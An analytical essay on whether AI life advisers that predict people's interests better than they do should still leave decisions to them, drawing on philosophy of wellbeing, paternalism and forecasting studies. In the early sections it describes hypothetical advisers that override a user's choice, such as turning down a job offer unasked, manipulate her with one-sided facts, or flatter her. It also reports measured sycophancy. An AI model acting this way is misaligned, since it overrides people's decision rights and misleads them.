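# Preserving human autonomy as AI advisers surpass human judgment

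## What an adviser that knows better puts in question

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy means governing one's own life. Liberal thinkers have defended it on several grounds. One, which John Stuart Mill made famous, is that people know their own interests better than anyone who might decide for them. Artificial intelligence calls that claim into question. People already ask AI systems about jobs, health and relationships. A system with access to years of a person's messages and the outcomes of thousands of similar choices might become better than that person at judging what is good for them. Whoever builds or regulates such a system would have to decide how it should treat a choice it judges to be a mistake.

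Suppose Joan has two job offers, one of which would be better for her. In choices like this, to use invented numbers, she picks the better job 60% of the time, and her AI adviser would pick it 90% of the time. A problem arises only when the two disagree. In a hundred such choices, Joan is wrong 40 times and the adviser 10 times. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 4 times, which leaves 36 choices in which only the adviser is right and 6 in which only Joan is. The adviser is therefore right in about 86% of their 42 disagreements. If their mistakes aren't independent, that figure can differ, but it can't fall below 80%, its value when they never make the same mistake. Someone who knew only these records would bet on the adviser every time Joan rejected its advice, and presumably Joan would too.

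Asking AI for personal advice is already common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives, and about a quarter of those conversations concerned work and careers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) polled 1,505 US adults in May 2026. Of those who used large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, 43% used them for major decisions, and 34% said a model had played a role in a career change. More intimate uses are rarer. One in ten US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots for emotional support.

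People also act on the advice AI gives them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of this group said they had followed its advice. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because it is self-reported and about 60% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies said the same. Still, more than 60% reported following even the highest-stakes advice.

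### Three things that "autonomy" covers

The word "autonomy" has too many meanings to be much use in judging an adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists four that the philosopher Joel Feinberg identified: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express sovereignty over oneself. For an AI adviser, three things need separate names.

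A *decision right* entitles a person to settle a matter by their own choice, wise or not. Joan has this right over her job if neither other people nor her software may accept an offer she has not chosen. *Capacity for self-direction* is the skill and habit of forming aims, weighing options and acting on the result. *Felt autonomy*, which is not on Feinberg's list, is the experience of acting willingly and according to one's own values. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires.

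An adviser can damage any one of these without damaging the others. Suppose Joan's adviser gives her a verdict within a second and she takes it, then chooses flats, doctors and schools the same way for ten years. She has kept every decision right she had, and she may feel entirely free. But she has not weighed two options against each other in a decade, and without the adviser she might well be worse at it than when she began. Now suppose the adviser has access to her inbox and turns down the worse offer while she is still thinking. This violates her decision right but leaves her capacity for self-direction intact, and whether her felt autonomy suffers depends on whether she finds out. A stricter adviser might refuse to give any verdict until Joan had written down what she wanted from the next five years and defended it against objections. That would probably build her capacity and leave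 the decision with her, but she might hate it and feel pushed around in a choice that was supposed to be her own.

Manipulation is harder to classify. Suppose the adviser mentions only the pleasant facts about the better job, and Joan gladly takes it. Her choice settled the matter and felt like her own, so she would give the adviser top scores on a questionnaire about felt autonomy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts independence from other people's manipulation as one component of self-rule, alongside the capacity to rule oneself, and Joan based her choice on one-sided evidence.

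### What "better for her" means

The 90% figure makes sense only if one of the jobs really is better for Joan, and philosophers have long disagreed about what would make it better. A person's *interests*, or wellbeing, are whatever makes their life go well for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of wellbeing into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. The choice among them can make a large difference. Suppose one of Joan's offers is at a friendly, well-paid insurance office ten minutes from her home, and the other is a poorly paid post on an archaeological dig abroad, which she has wanted since she was sixteen.

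Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The classic hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its duration and intensity. On this view, knowing Joan's interests better means forecasting her experience better, including how soon the novelty of the dig will wear off and how dull the office will get. Joan knows best how she feels today, but it is much less clear that she knows best how she will feel in her third winter on the dig. The experience of many other people could help an adviser a good deal with that forecast, and someone could check it, at least roughly, by asking Joan later.

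On desire theories, Joan's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not getting it feels pleasant. It seems hard for an adviser to judge this better than she can, since the desires are hers. But a theory that counts only present desires has awkward results. In the encyclopedia's example, an angry boy wants for a moment to shoot himself to spite his mother, and nobody thinks his life would go best if he did. So some theorists count instead what a person would want if fully informed of the facts. They are moved by the case of a young man who grew up in a monastery and turns down work outside it as a cook or a gardener, with no idea what either life is like. Joan, similarly, has never spent a winter on a dig, so an adviser with more of the facts might know better than she does what she would want if she had them too.

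According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a desire theory requires that the person actually have the desire, so something Joan would want only if she knew more does her no good until she wants it. An adviser would therefore have to get her to want it first, and an adviser that is free to change what people want can easily make its advice right by changing their desires to match.

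Objective list theories name goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that benefit people for some reason other than the pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. On these theories, knowing better requires the right list and the right weights as well as the facts. Joan and her adviser could agree on every detail of both jobs and still disagree about which is better for her, because the adviser ranks knowledge above comfort and she does not. Successful predictions, however many, would not show that its ranking is better than hers. According to the encyclopedia, reflective judgment is all that anyone has to go on in drawing up such a list or in defending the rival theories. Some philosophers also put autonomy itself on the list, meaning living one's own life by one's own informed reflection. If they are right, a job that Joan chose could be better for her than the same job chosen by somebody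 else. The 90% figure would leave out this difference, because it counts only which job she ends up with.

So an adviser could be right 90% of the time about what Joan will enjoy and do no better than chance on what she most deeply wants. That difference matters for the office and the dig, where the theories disagree. When the theories agree, as they do that a job under a violent boss is bad for her, the claim that an adviser knows better is easier to defend.

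### Paternalism

Even if everyone agreed on a theory of wellbeing, it would not follow that the adviser may act on it. A philosopher can hold demanding views about what is good for people and still think that nobody may force it on them.

*Paternalism* is interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without that person's consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. On this account, an adviser that deletes the worse employer's email for Joan's own good is acting paternalistically, but one that gives her advice she asked for is not, even if the advice is blunt. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. This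 definition suits AI advisers better, since most of them cannot stop anyone from taking a job but all of them can affect how a person thinks about it.

Two of the encyclopedia's distinctions affect what better knowledge could justify. Weak paternalists would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends. Strong paternalists would also interfere with ends they think mistaken. If Joan wants above all to see her children in the evenings and is about to accept a job with night shifts, an adviser needs only better facts to see her mistake. If she knows about the shifts and prefers the career, the adviser would have to know better than she does what is worth wanting, which is a much larger claim. Soft paternalists would stop a person only long enough to find out whether they are acting voluntarily and know what they are doing. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop even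 a person who meets both conditions.

Nudges are a borderline case. A nudge changes how options appear to a person without removing any of them or making them much costlier, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level. An adviser that lists the better job first is nudging Joan, but it has to list one job first, so no adviser could follow a rule against all influence.

### Reliance, delegation and deference

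*Reliance* means following an AI's advice while still making the decision. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person can rely on a system without much trusting it. In the research they review, over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is being able to tell the two kinds of advice apart and acting accordingly. By that standard, accepting everything an accurate system recommends is not appropriate reliance, however good the results.

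The standard becomes awkward once the adviser is much better than the user, as in Joan's case. She is right 60% of the time if she overrules the adviser whenever they disagree, and 90% of the time if she always follows it. To do better than 90%, she would have to be right more often than wrong when she overrules it. But of the 42 cases in which they disagree, she alone is right in 6 and she alone is wrong in 36, and she thinks she is right in all of them.

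*Delegation* is handing over the decision itself. Joan delegates if she tells the adviser to accept whichever offer is better and let her know where to turn up on Monday. If she reads a recommendation and then accepts that job herself, she has relied on the adviser but not delegated. As a rough test, she has delegated if she will have a new job without doing anything further. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use the term more broadly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They say that delegation transfers decision authority to the system, but they count as delegation any case in which a user lets the AI's answer stand. The line also blurs in practice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept the final say.

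An AI shows *deference to the user*, by contrast, when it judges the office better for Joan but leaves her choice of the dig standing. Philosophers of knowledge use "deference" for the opposite relation. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses users who let an AI's output replace their own reasons for believing something. Deference to the user does not require silence or flattery. A deferring adviser can tell Joan plainly that she is making a mistake and then help her pack for the dig. A chatbot that tells her the plan is wonderful when the evidence suggests otherwise misinforms her, which does not serve her decision right. Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of the guidance conversations it studied.

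### The question, and the order of decisions

An AI could give Joan two different reasons for helping her pack. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, lists sample phrases in which an AI leaves a decision to the person. They include "This is ultimately your decision to make" and "I can offer perspectives, but you know your situation best". The study files both under the same heading, but the first appeals to a decision right. The second appeals to the *epistemic argument for liberty*, which holds that people should choose for themselves because they know their own interests best, a premise that is false in Joan's case.

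If an AI should defer to its user because the user knows better, does it still have reason to defer when it knows more? *Positive Alignment (2026)*, a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, raises the practical questions of when a system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. A defender of deference could deny that the AI knows more, or give other reasons to defer that hold even if it does.

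That fixes the order of the decisions. The first is whether the adviser does know better, and on which account of interests. If it does not, the epistemic argument still holds, and the adviser should defer because people know their own interests best. If it does, someone has to work out which of the other arguments for letting people choose never depended on the chooser's knowing best, and whether better judgment could give anyone a right to decide. Much then depends on what autonomy is worth, both in itself and through its effects on motivation and wellbeing, on which psychologists have evidence. The answers will be hardest to apply to a user who wants the adviser to take over. If Joan asks it to choose this job, the next one and her flat, the developer has to know what the system should tell her. The developer also has to choose whether to train for people's long-run wellbeing or for their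 continuing ability and entitlement to direct their own lives, and then find a way to write that aim into a training objective. Fiction about benevolent machines in charge offers an easy way to test the resulting design. After release, someone has to measure whether users like Joan still make their own decisions.

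## Checking whether an AI knows a person's interests better than the person does

Nobody measured Joan's 60% or her adviser's 90%. To get real figures, an evaluator would first have to decide what makes an answer right. The adviser might be right that Joan will take the dig, that after a year there she would rate her life at six out of ten, or that the office would be better for her. The evaluator can check the predicted choice within a week and the predicted rating after a year, but no later event settles whether the office would have been better.

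These are easy to confuse. An adviser that predicted every one of Joan's choices would predict her mistakes too, so skill at predicting choices is no evidence of knowing her interests better than she does. To know better, the adviser has to disagree with her sometimes and be right. Forecasting her satisfaction comes closer to knowing her interests, and on a hedonist view it may be nearly enough. Other theories of wellbeing require something more, which some philosophers have tried to supply by imagining a version of the person who is better placed to judge.

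### The advice of a fully informed self

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism* (both 1986) that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he craves milk.

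The definition is about what the informed self wants *for the actual self*, which can differ from what the informed self wants for itself. An informed Joan doesn't need a guidebook to the dig, since she already knows what is in it, but she would want the uninformed Joan to read one. Eliezer Yudkowsky later proposed a related idea, extrapolated volition, as an aim for AI.

An AI adviser might try to find out what Joan would want if she knew what the adviser knows. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how this informed self could get her information. To rank the dig against the office fairly, she has to know from the inside what each of them, and every other life Joan could lead, is like. But some lives can't be known from the inside by someone who also knows the others, such as Sobel's example of an Amish life led in ignorance of what the rest of society offers.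 If the informed self lives through the possible lives in turn, each one changes how the next one feels. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has to compare them in a state that no human being has ever been in, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust the result. She might also see Joan's actual life the way people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and want Joan to die.

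In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions the authority of a person's fully informed self. What people take from an experience depends on their temperament and values, and experiencing every possible life would change both. The woman Joan became might be colder than Joan is now, or bored by everything she loves. Joan could reasonably ask why that woman's wishes should settle what is good for her now.

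A defender can relax the standard so that the informed Joan has learned only the facts that bear on this choice, in a way that leaves her character unchanged. I think that version works when one fact decides the matter, as with a job that turns out to involve night shifts, because Joan can confirm the advice herself once she has the fact. It gets harder to apply the more the informed Joan differs from the actual one. With an AI adviser, the developer has to choose which facts to add and when to stop. Nobody can check the system's simulation of a fully informed Joan for accuracy, because there is no such person to compare it with.

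### Experiences that change the standard

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different difficulty. Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way no description could, and some also change what people care about. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try, but they are saying this as vampires. Her realistic example is having a first child.

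Suppose the adviser correctly forecasts that Joan would rate her life eight out of ten after five years on digs and be glad she went, and that she would give the same rating after five years in the office and be glad she stayed. On digs she would come to value independence and think of the office as suffocating, while in the office she would come to value being near her family and think of the dig as a childish fantasy. The adviser can forecast her feelings correctly and still be unable to say which job is better for her.

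A gap between the two ratings wouldn't necessarily help. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman discusses a teenager who has a baby, loves the child and is later glad she had it. Her gladness is sincere, but it doesn't show that waiting would have been a worse choice.

One reply to Paul is that a person can learn a good deal from other people's reports about how a choice is likely to turn out, even if the reports can't convey what it is like. That seems right, and it favors an adviser with many reports to draw on, but it doesn't address the change in the values by which the person judges the outcome. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become, and a forecast of satisfaction doesn't answer that question. Most choices people bring to a chatbot are less dramatic, though.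 Choosing between two similar insurance jobs would probably leave Joan's values about the same, so her later satisfaction would be a fair test.

### How well people forecast their own lives

The oldest evidence that mechanical methods can beat human judgment about people comes from comparisons with experts. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies and found that simple statistical formulas did about as well as clinicians or better in all but one. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

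These studies compared formulas with professionals judging somebody else, but Joan is judging herself, and she knows things about herself that no file contains. In Meehl's example of why that matters, a formula may reliably predict that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Users know many such facts about themselves that their adviser doesn't have.

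People don't always use what they know, though. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) summarises decades of research in which people underestimated how long their tasks would take and overestimated how often they would act generously. They base their forecasts on their current plan and disregard how similar plans went. Observers give more weight to past results, and peers predict a person's exam score more accurately than the person does. Outsiders can be too optimistic as well. The paper's own finding is that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals.

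Choosing a job also means predicting one's feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. People often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings, partly because they picture the event and forget what else will be happening in their lives (see the review by Wilson and Gilbert, 2003). For example, they overestimate how unhappy they will be after being denied a promotion and how happy they will be after winning a prize.

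In 2009 Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people predict their own feelings better from a stranger's experience than by imagining the event. Harvard University's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) describes an experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman, a stranger, had enjoyed dating him. The women with the stranger's report predicted more accurately, with half the error of the others according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. In a second experiment, people predicted how they would feel on getting negative feedback about their personality. Those who knew only how a stranger had felt predicted their own reaction better than those who had read the feedback itself. Participants in both experiments expected the opposite.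 The samples were small, with 25 forecasts of dates and 88 of feedback, and findings about a five-minute date may not apply to larger decisions such as choosing a career.

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) quotes the study's explanation that a stranger's report should be more accurate than a person's own forecast when people differ little from one another and imagine the future badly. To make this more exact, let *d* be the standard deviation of how much different people enjoy the same thing, and *s* the typical error of a person's own forecast. A single stranger's report is off by about √2 × *d*, because the stranger and the forecaster each differ from the average. The average of many strangers' reports is off by only *d*.

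Suppose satisfaction with posts like the dig varies by 2 points on a ten-point scale, and Joan's own forecasts are typically off by 2.5. One former digger's report would be off by about 2.8 points, so Joan should trust her own forecast instead. The average of a thousand diggers' reports would be off by 2, which makes it a better guide than her forecast. A system with access to those reports could therefore predict Joan's satisfaction better than she can while knowing nothing about her. It would need information about her to get its error much below 2 points, or to help her if she is unlike most people who go on digs.

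People also have some ability to predict their own feelings. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, participants forecast how they would feel the next day. For each point by which someone expected to feel more positive than their own average, they felt about 0.26 points more positive. People whose average forecast was one point higher than someone else's tended to feel 0.83 points more positive than that person. So people seem to know their usual mood well but only partly predict how tomorrow's mood will differ from it.

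### What other people and data traces add

Self-knowledge is also uneven. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of their own traits with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked all the ratings against behavior in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were better judges of intellect, where vanity biases self-ratings. All three groups judged extraversion about equally well. On this evidence, Mill's premise holds for only some facts about a person. Joan probably knows best whether isolation makes her anxious, but a former supervisor may know better whether she is good at archaeology.

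*Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Wu Youyou and colleagues, 2015) used the pages that 86,220 Facebook users had liked to predict their personality scores. The predictions correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.56, against 0.49 for their friends' ratings. With about 300 likes, the computer was more accurate than a spouse, which led to headlines about a machine that knows you better than your partner does. But because the study measured accuracy against people's own questionnaires, this test couldn't show that the computer judged people better than they judged themselves. In other tests more relevant to that question, the computer's scores predicted some outcomes, such as substance use, better than people's own personality scores did.

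### Digital twins

Researchers now build "digital twins" by giving a language model a long description of one person and asking it to answer questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best results so far. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, who also completed surveys. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted answers it had not seen on the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family.

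Given both interview and survey data, the model matched 72.8% of people's answers. People matched their own answers 79.5% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, and guessing the most common answer to each question scored 59.3%. The model's improvement over guessing was about two-thirds of the improvement from using people's own earlier answers. In economic games played for real money, adding the interview and survey data to demographics didn't improve predictions. The typical error was 0.29 with interview and survey data and 0.27 with demographics alone, while people's own error on a retest was 0.21.

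Digital twins do worse on harder tests. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20 across 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy score was 0.748, barely above the 0.746 for twins built from 14 demographic facts. Random answers scored 0.629.

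*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a twin can score well while capturing little about the individual. It splits each answer into the average person's answer to the question, the individual's general tendency to answer high or low, their particular view of that question, and noise. For example, someone's particular views might include liking jazz more than most people do and disliking cilantro more. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, particular views made up 54.8% of the variation around the average answers, and general tendencies only 6.4%. The model recovered about a tenth of the variation in particular views. In all four datasets examined, giving everyone the average answer scored higher than using the model.

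When the researchers matched people with predictions made for somebody else, the small correlation they had found nearly vanished, so the model was using real information about individuals. It recovered roughly a quarter of people's particular views on policy questions, but under 1% on the others. By the earlier algebra, though, explaining a tenth of the variation between people would help an adviser little with Joan, reducing its typical error about the dig from 2 points to 1.9. Joan's own earlier answers, had she given any, would be far more useful, because in the same dataset people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of their stable particular views.

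Most of the models in that analysis are well behind the current ones, and survey answers contain less about a person than years of private messages. Park and colleagues' results suggest that better material helps on some subjects. But the general warning still applies in late 2026. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models by having them fill in personality questionnaires for people whose writing they had read. Many of the models stayed close to generic expectations, even where the average error was low. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia (2026) found that such systems do best on common patterns of response and worst on subjective or rare ones, which may include the responses of a woman who has wanted to go on an archaeological dig since she was sixteen.

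Predictions of life satisfaction are also pulled toward the average. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested six current models by giving them profiles of World Values Survey respondents and asking how satisfied each person was with life. The predictions largely preserved the differences between social groups but varied far less than people's real answers. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) also found problems with predictions at the extremes. That is worrying in an adviser, since very unhappy people may need good advice most.

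Daily moods have also been difficult to predict. The machine-learning models in *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context* explained about 6% of the variation in people's moods. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* reports good predictions immediately after about two weeks of training on the same people, but does not show whether they would remain accurate weeks or months later. Joan's choice requires a forecast at least a year ahead.

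### Predicting what someone would choose

Language models do better at judging what people in general want from life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote short life stories that varied in things such as income, length of life and hardship at work, and asked roughly 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. Its pick predicted a person's choice better than another person's pick did, and the researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. The survey results weren't yet public, so the model couldn't have memorised them. The researchers do not claim that the model can reveal what a specific individual prefers.

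For individuals, the most developed work is in medicine, where someone sometimes has to guess what an unconscious patient would have chosen. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions of the model predicted more accurately than the person's own partner. Here too, the model outperformed someone else's guess, but the study did not test whether it could identify participants' interests better than they could. The study defined the correct answer as each participant's stated preference.

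Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further by training a language model on a patient's own writings. They admit that the result would be hard to check, because a patient who dies can't confirm the prediction and one who recovers may have changed in the meantime. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the writings reveal the patient's wishes, people can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will predict what is typical while sounding personal. The second half of that objection fits the findings on digital twins well. The first half seems weaker to me, since a model might find a pattern across ten years of messages that no relative has time to read.

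Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Joan, unlike these patients, is awake, so the adviser can ask her what she would choose.

### Whether the advice does people good

An adviser can help Joan without knowing her well if it knows enough about jobs. Financial advice is a good test of this idea, because most people would rather not be poor in old age, whatever their theory of wellbeing. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 people wrote requests for advice. The researchers gave these requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people, who then followed the advice from age 22 to 90. The advice brought them closer to what standard economic models recommend. Blumberg (2026),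 in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that most of the simulated people over 30 built up meaningful savings, whereas around 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000.

This is reasonable evidence that the models' advice reflects some knowledge about saving that many users don't act on. However, the simulated people followed every instruction, and the economists' model defined success. The weaknesses again concern individuals. Requests written by people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at 60. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to an otherwise identical request, the models recommended fewer shares. The researchers could not say whether this was bias or a sensible guess about women's circumstances, which a system that knew the particular woman would not have needed to make.

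Expert opinion is another possible measure. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies in which experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. But experts reading a reply can judge only whether the advice looks good, because they don't learn what happened to the person who asked.

Luettgau and colleagues, working for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did follow people up in their trial of GPT-4o's advice. They randomly assigned the 2,302 participants to one of eight versions of the advice conversation or to the control chat about hobbies. The versions varied in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete actions, and whether the model had access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Participants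 answered questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into a single wellbeing score. About 95% of participants returned for the last round.

More people reported following the advice (75.6%) than the suggestions from the hobby chats (59.5%), and giving the model personal details raised the rate for advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing showed no similar gain. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 below the hobby group to 0.04 above. Giving the model personal details raised wellbeing by 0.05 points at follow-up, but even then the advice did no better than the hobby chats.

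People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't. But the same was true in the control group, where the difference was if anything larger. Acting on almost any suggestion may do people good, or the people who act on suggestions may have been about to improve anyway.

In the trial, most people took the advice but ended up no better off, on average, than people who had talked about gardening or football. The interval leaves little room for an average gain above 0.04 points, so the result can't be explained simply by a small sample. This matters for developers, who can see that users take a system's advice and come back for more, and may mistake that for evidence that the advice is good.

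The trial is much weaker evidence on whether an AI can know people's interests better than they do. The researchers didn't record what each participant would otherwise have done, so the results can't show how often GPT-4o disagreed with someone's own plan, or who was right when it did. Few people who took its advice to look for a new job would have started one within three weeks. One good decision may also barely change a score that covers sleep, mood and friendships. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had only twenty minutes of conversation and, at most, some questionnaire answers to go on. A current system with years of context might give much better advice, or it might just persuade more people to follow its advice. This trial can't show which is more likely.

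### A test on the job offers

An evaluator could test this more directly by recruiting several hundred people who, like Joan, have two job offers. Before consulting the adviser, each person predicts how satisfied they would be with each job after a year, on a scale of one to ten. The adviser makes the same forecasts from the data it would normally have, and the evaluator seals them because reading a forecast could change how someone feels about the job. A third set of forecasts uses only the average rating from other people in similar jobs. After a year, everyone rates the job they took.

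Suppose Joan forecast 9 for the dig, while the adviser's forecast and the average were both 6. She goes, and a year later she rates it 7. Her squared error is 4, compared with 1 for the adviser and the average. The adviser was more accurate than Joan, but no more accurate than a table of averages. Over several hundred people, the evaluator can compare the mean squared errors and check, as Ahn and colleagues did, whether the adviser can predict which people will like a job more than most others do.

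The adviser could clearly beat Joan on this score without being better at choosing her job. If she overrates every job by two points, she will lose badly to the adviser but still pick the right job every time, because the error doesn't change which job she rates higher. Her decision depends on the difference between the two jobs, which can't be observed directly because she takes only one of them.

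Coin tosses could get around part of this problem. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), Steven Levitt had people who were stuck on a major decision use a coin toss to help them decide. Those assigned to make a change, such as quitting a job, were more likely to make it and were happier six months later than those assigned to stay put. An evaluator could do the same with volunteers who lean toward one job while the adviser favors the other. Coin tosses would assign half to their own favorite and half to the adviser's, and a year later the evaluator would compare the two groups' average satisfaction, keeping everyone in their assigned group, whichever job they took. This would measure who tends to be right when person and adviser disagree, which the opening example assumed, but only for people close to undecided. Someone who has wanted the dig since she was sixteen won't toss a coin for it, and an adviser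 that acted on its own judgment would override a person most in a case like hers.

The satisfaction score also leaves out several things that may matter to Joan:

- **A changed standard.** If a year on the dig alters what she values, her rating comes from a different judge. Asking her beforehand what she wants from the job, and checking later whether she got it, would help a little.
- **Goods other than satisfaction.** She may learn a great deal on the dig and be miserable, and theories of wellbeing disagree about how that year went.
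- **Rare disasters and slow effects.** A few hundred people and twelve months may reveal nothing about a one-in-a-thousand accident or a pension that turns out too small.
- **Having chosen for herself.** If autonomy is itself part of wellbeing, the rating misses it.

A good result would also apply only to the kind of choice tested. An adviser might make better forecasts than people do about ordinary office jobs, where it has thousands of reports and people differ little, but do no better than Joan on the dig. The evaluator should report results for each kind of choice separately, since one overall accuracy figure would hide the cases in which Joan has most reason to trust herself.

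## Finding which reasons for letting people choose depend on their knowing best

Suppose the job-offer test shows that, for ordinary office jobs, the adviser is right far more often than the people who have to choose. The epistemic argument for liberty then fails for those jobs. Any other argument for leaving the choice to Joan still works only if it doesn't also assume that she knows best. Mill combined several of these arguments, so it helps to separate his first.

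### Mill's premises

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends an adult's freedom to settle matters that mainly concern that adult. The epistemic argument takes up only a few sentences of the fourth chapter, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody cares as much about a person's wellbeing as that person does, except perhaps someone strongly attached to them.
2. People have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has.
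3. Outsiders who overrule a person therefore have to rely on general presumptions about people, which may be false.
4. Even when a presumption is true, outsiders are as likely as not to misapply it, because they see the particular case only from outside.
5. So when outsiders interfere, they will probably interfere wrongly.
6. Others should therefore advise and warn a person, but leave the decision to them.

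Knowing more about Joan would not make an AI, or the company that runs it, care more about her, so premise 1 still holds. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because a system that has read ten years of her messages may well know her circumstances better than she remembers them, though it may not know how anxious she gets when she is alone.

Premises 3 and 4 matter less than they seem to. The average rating from a thousand former diggers is a general presumption, but in the earlier example it predicted Joan's satisfaction better than she did. So even if the adviser knows as little about Joan as Mill assumed outsiders do, premise 5 could be false for any kind of choice in which people differ little and are bad at predicting their own satisfaction.

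Mill also considered outsiders who know the facts better. If an official sees someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn them, the official may pull them back, because nobody crossing a bridge wants to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the official should just warn them, since only they can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk. An adviser that is right 90% of the time can identify a risk but not a certainty, so by this rule it should only warn Joan.

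The Mill scholar Jonathan Riley reads the whole argument similarly. He takes Mill to claim only that a competent adult is the best judge of her own good *as she conceives it*, once she has the readily available information about things like the bridge or her own body, which other people may have to give her. Riley thinks this argument is sound, and much of what an AI knows doesn't undermine it. If Joan would turn down the job with night shifts as soon as she heard about them, the adviser can tell her. The argument fails only where Joan has heard everything useful the adviser knows and still misjudges what would serve her ends. An evaluator could count such cases by giving people the adviser's facts, without its verdict, before they choose.

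### Hayek's dispersed knowledge

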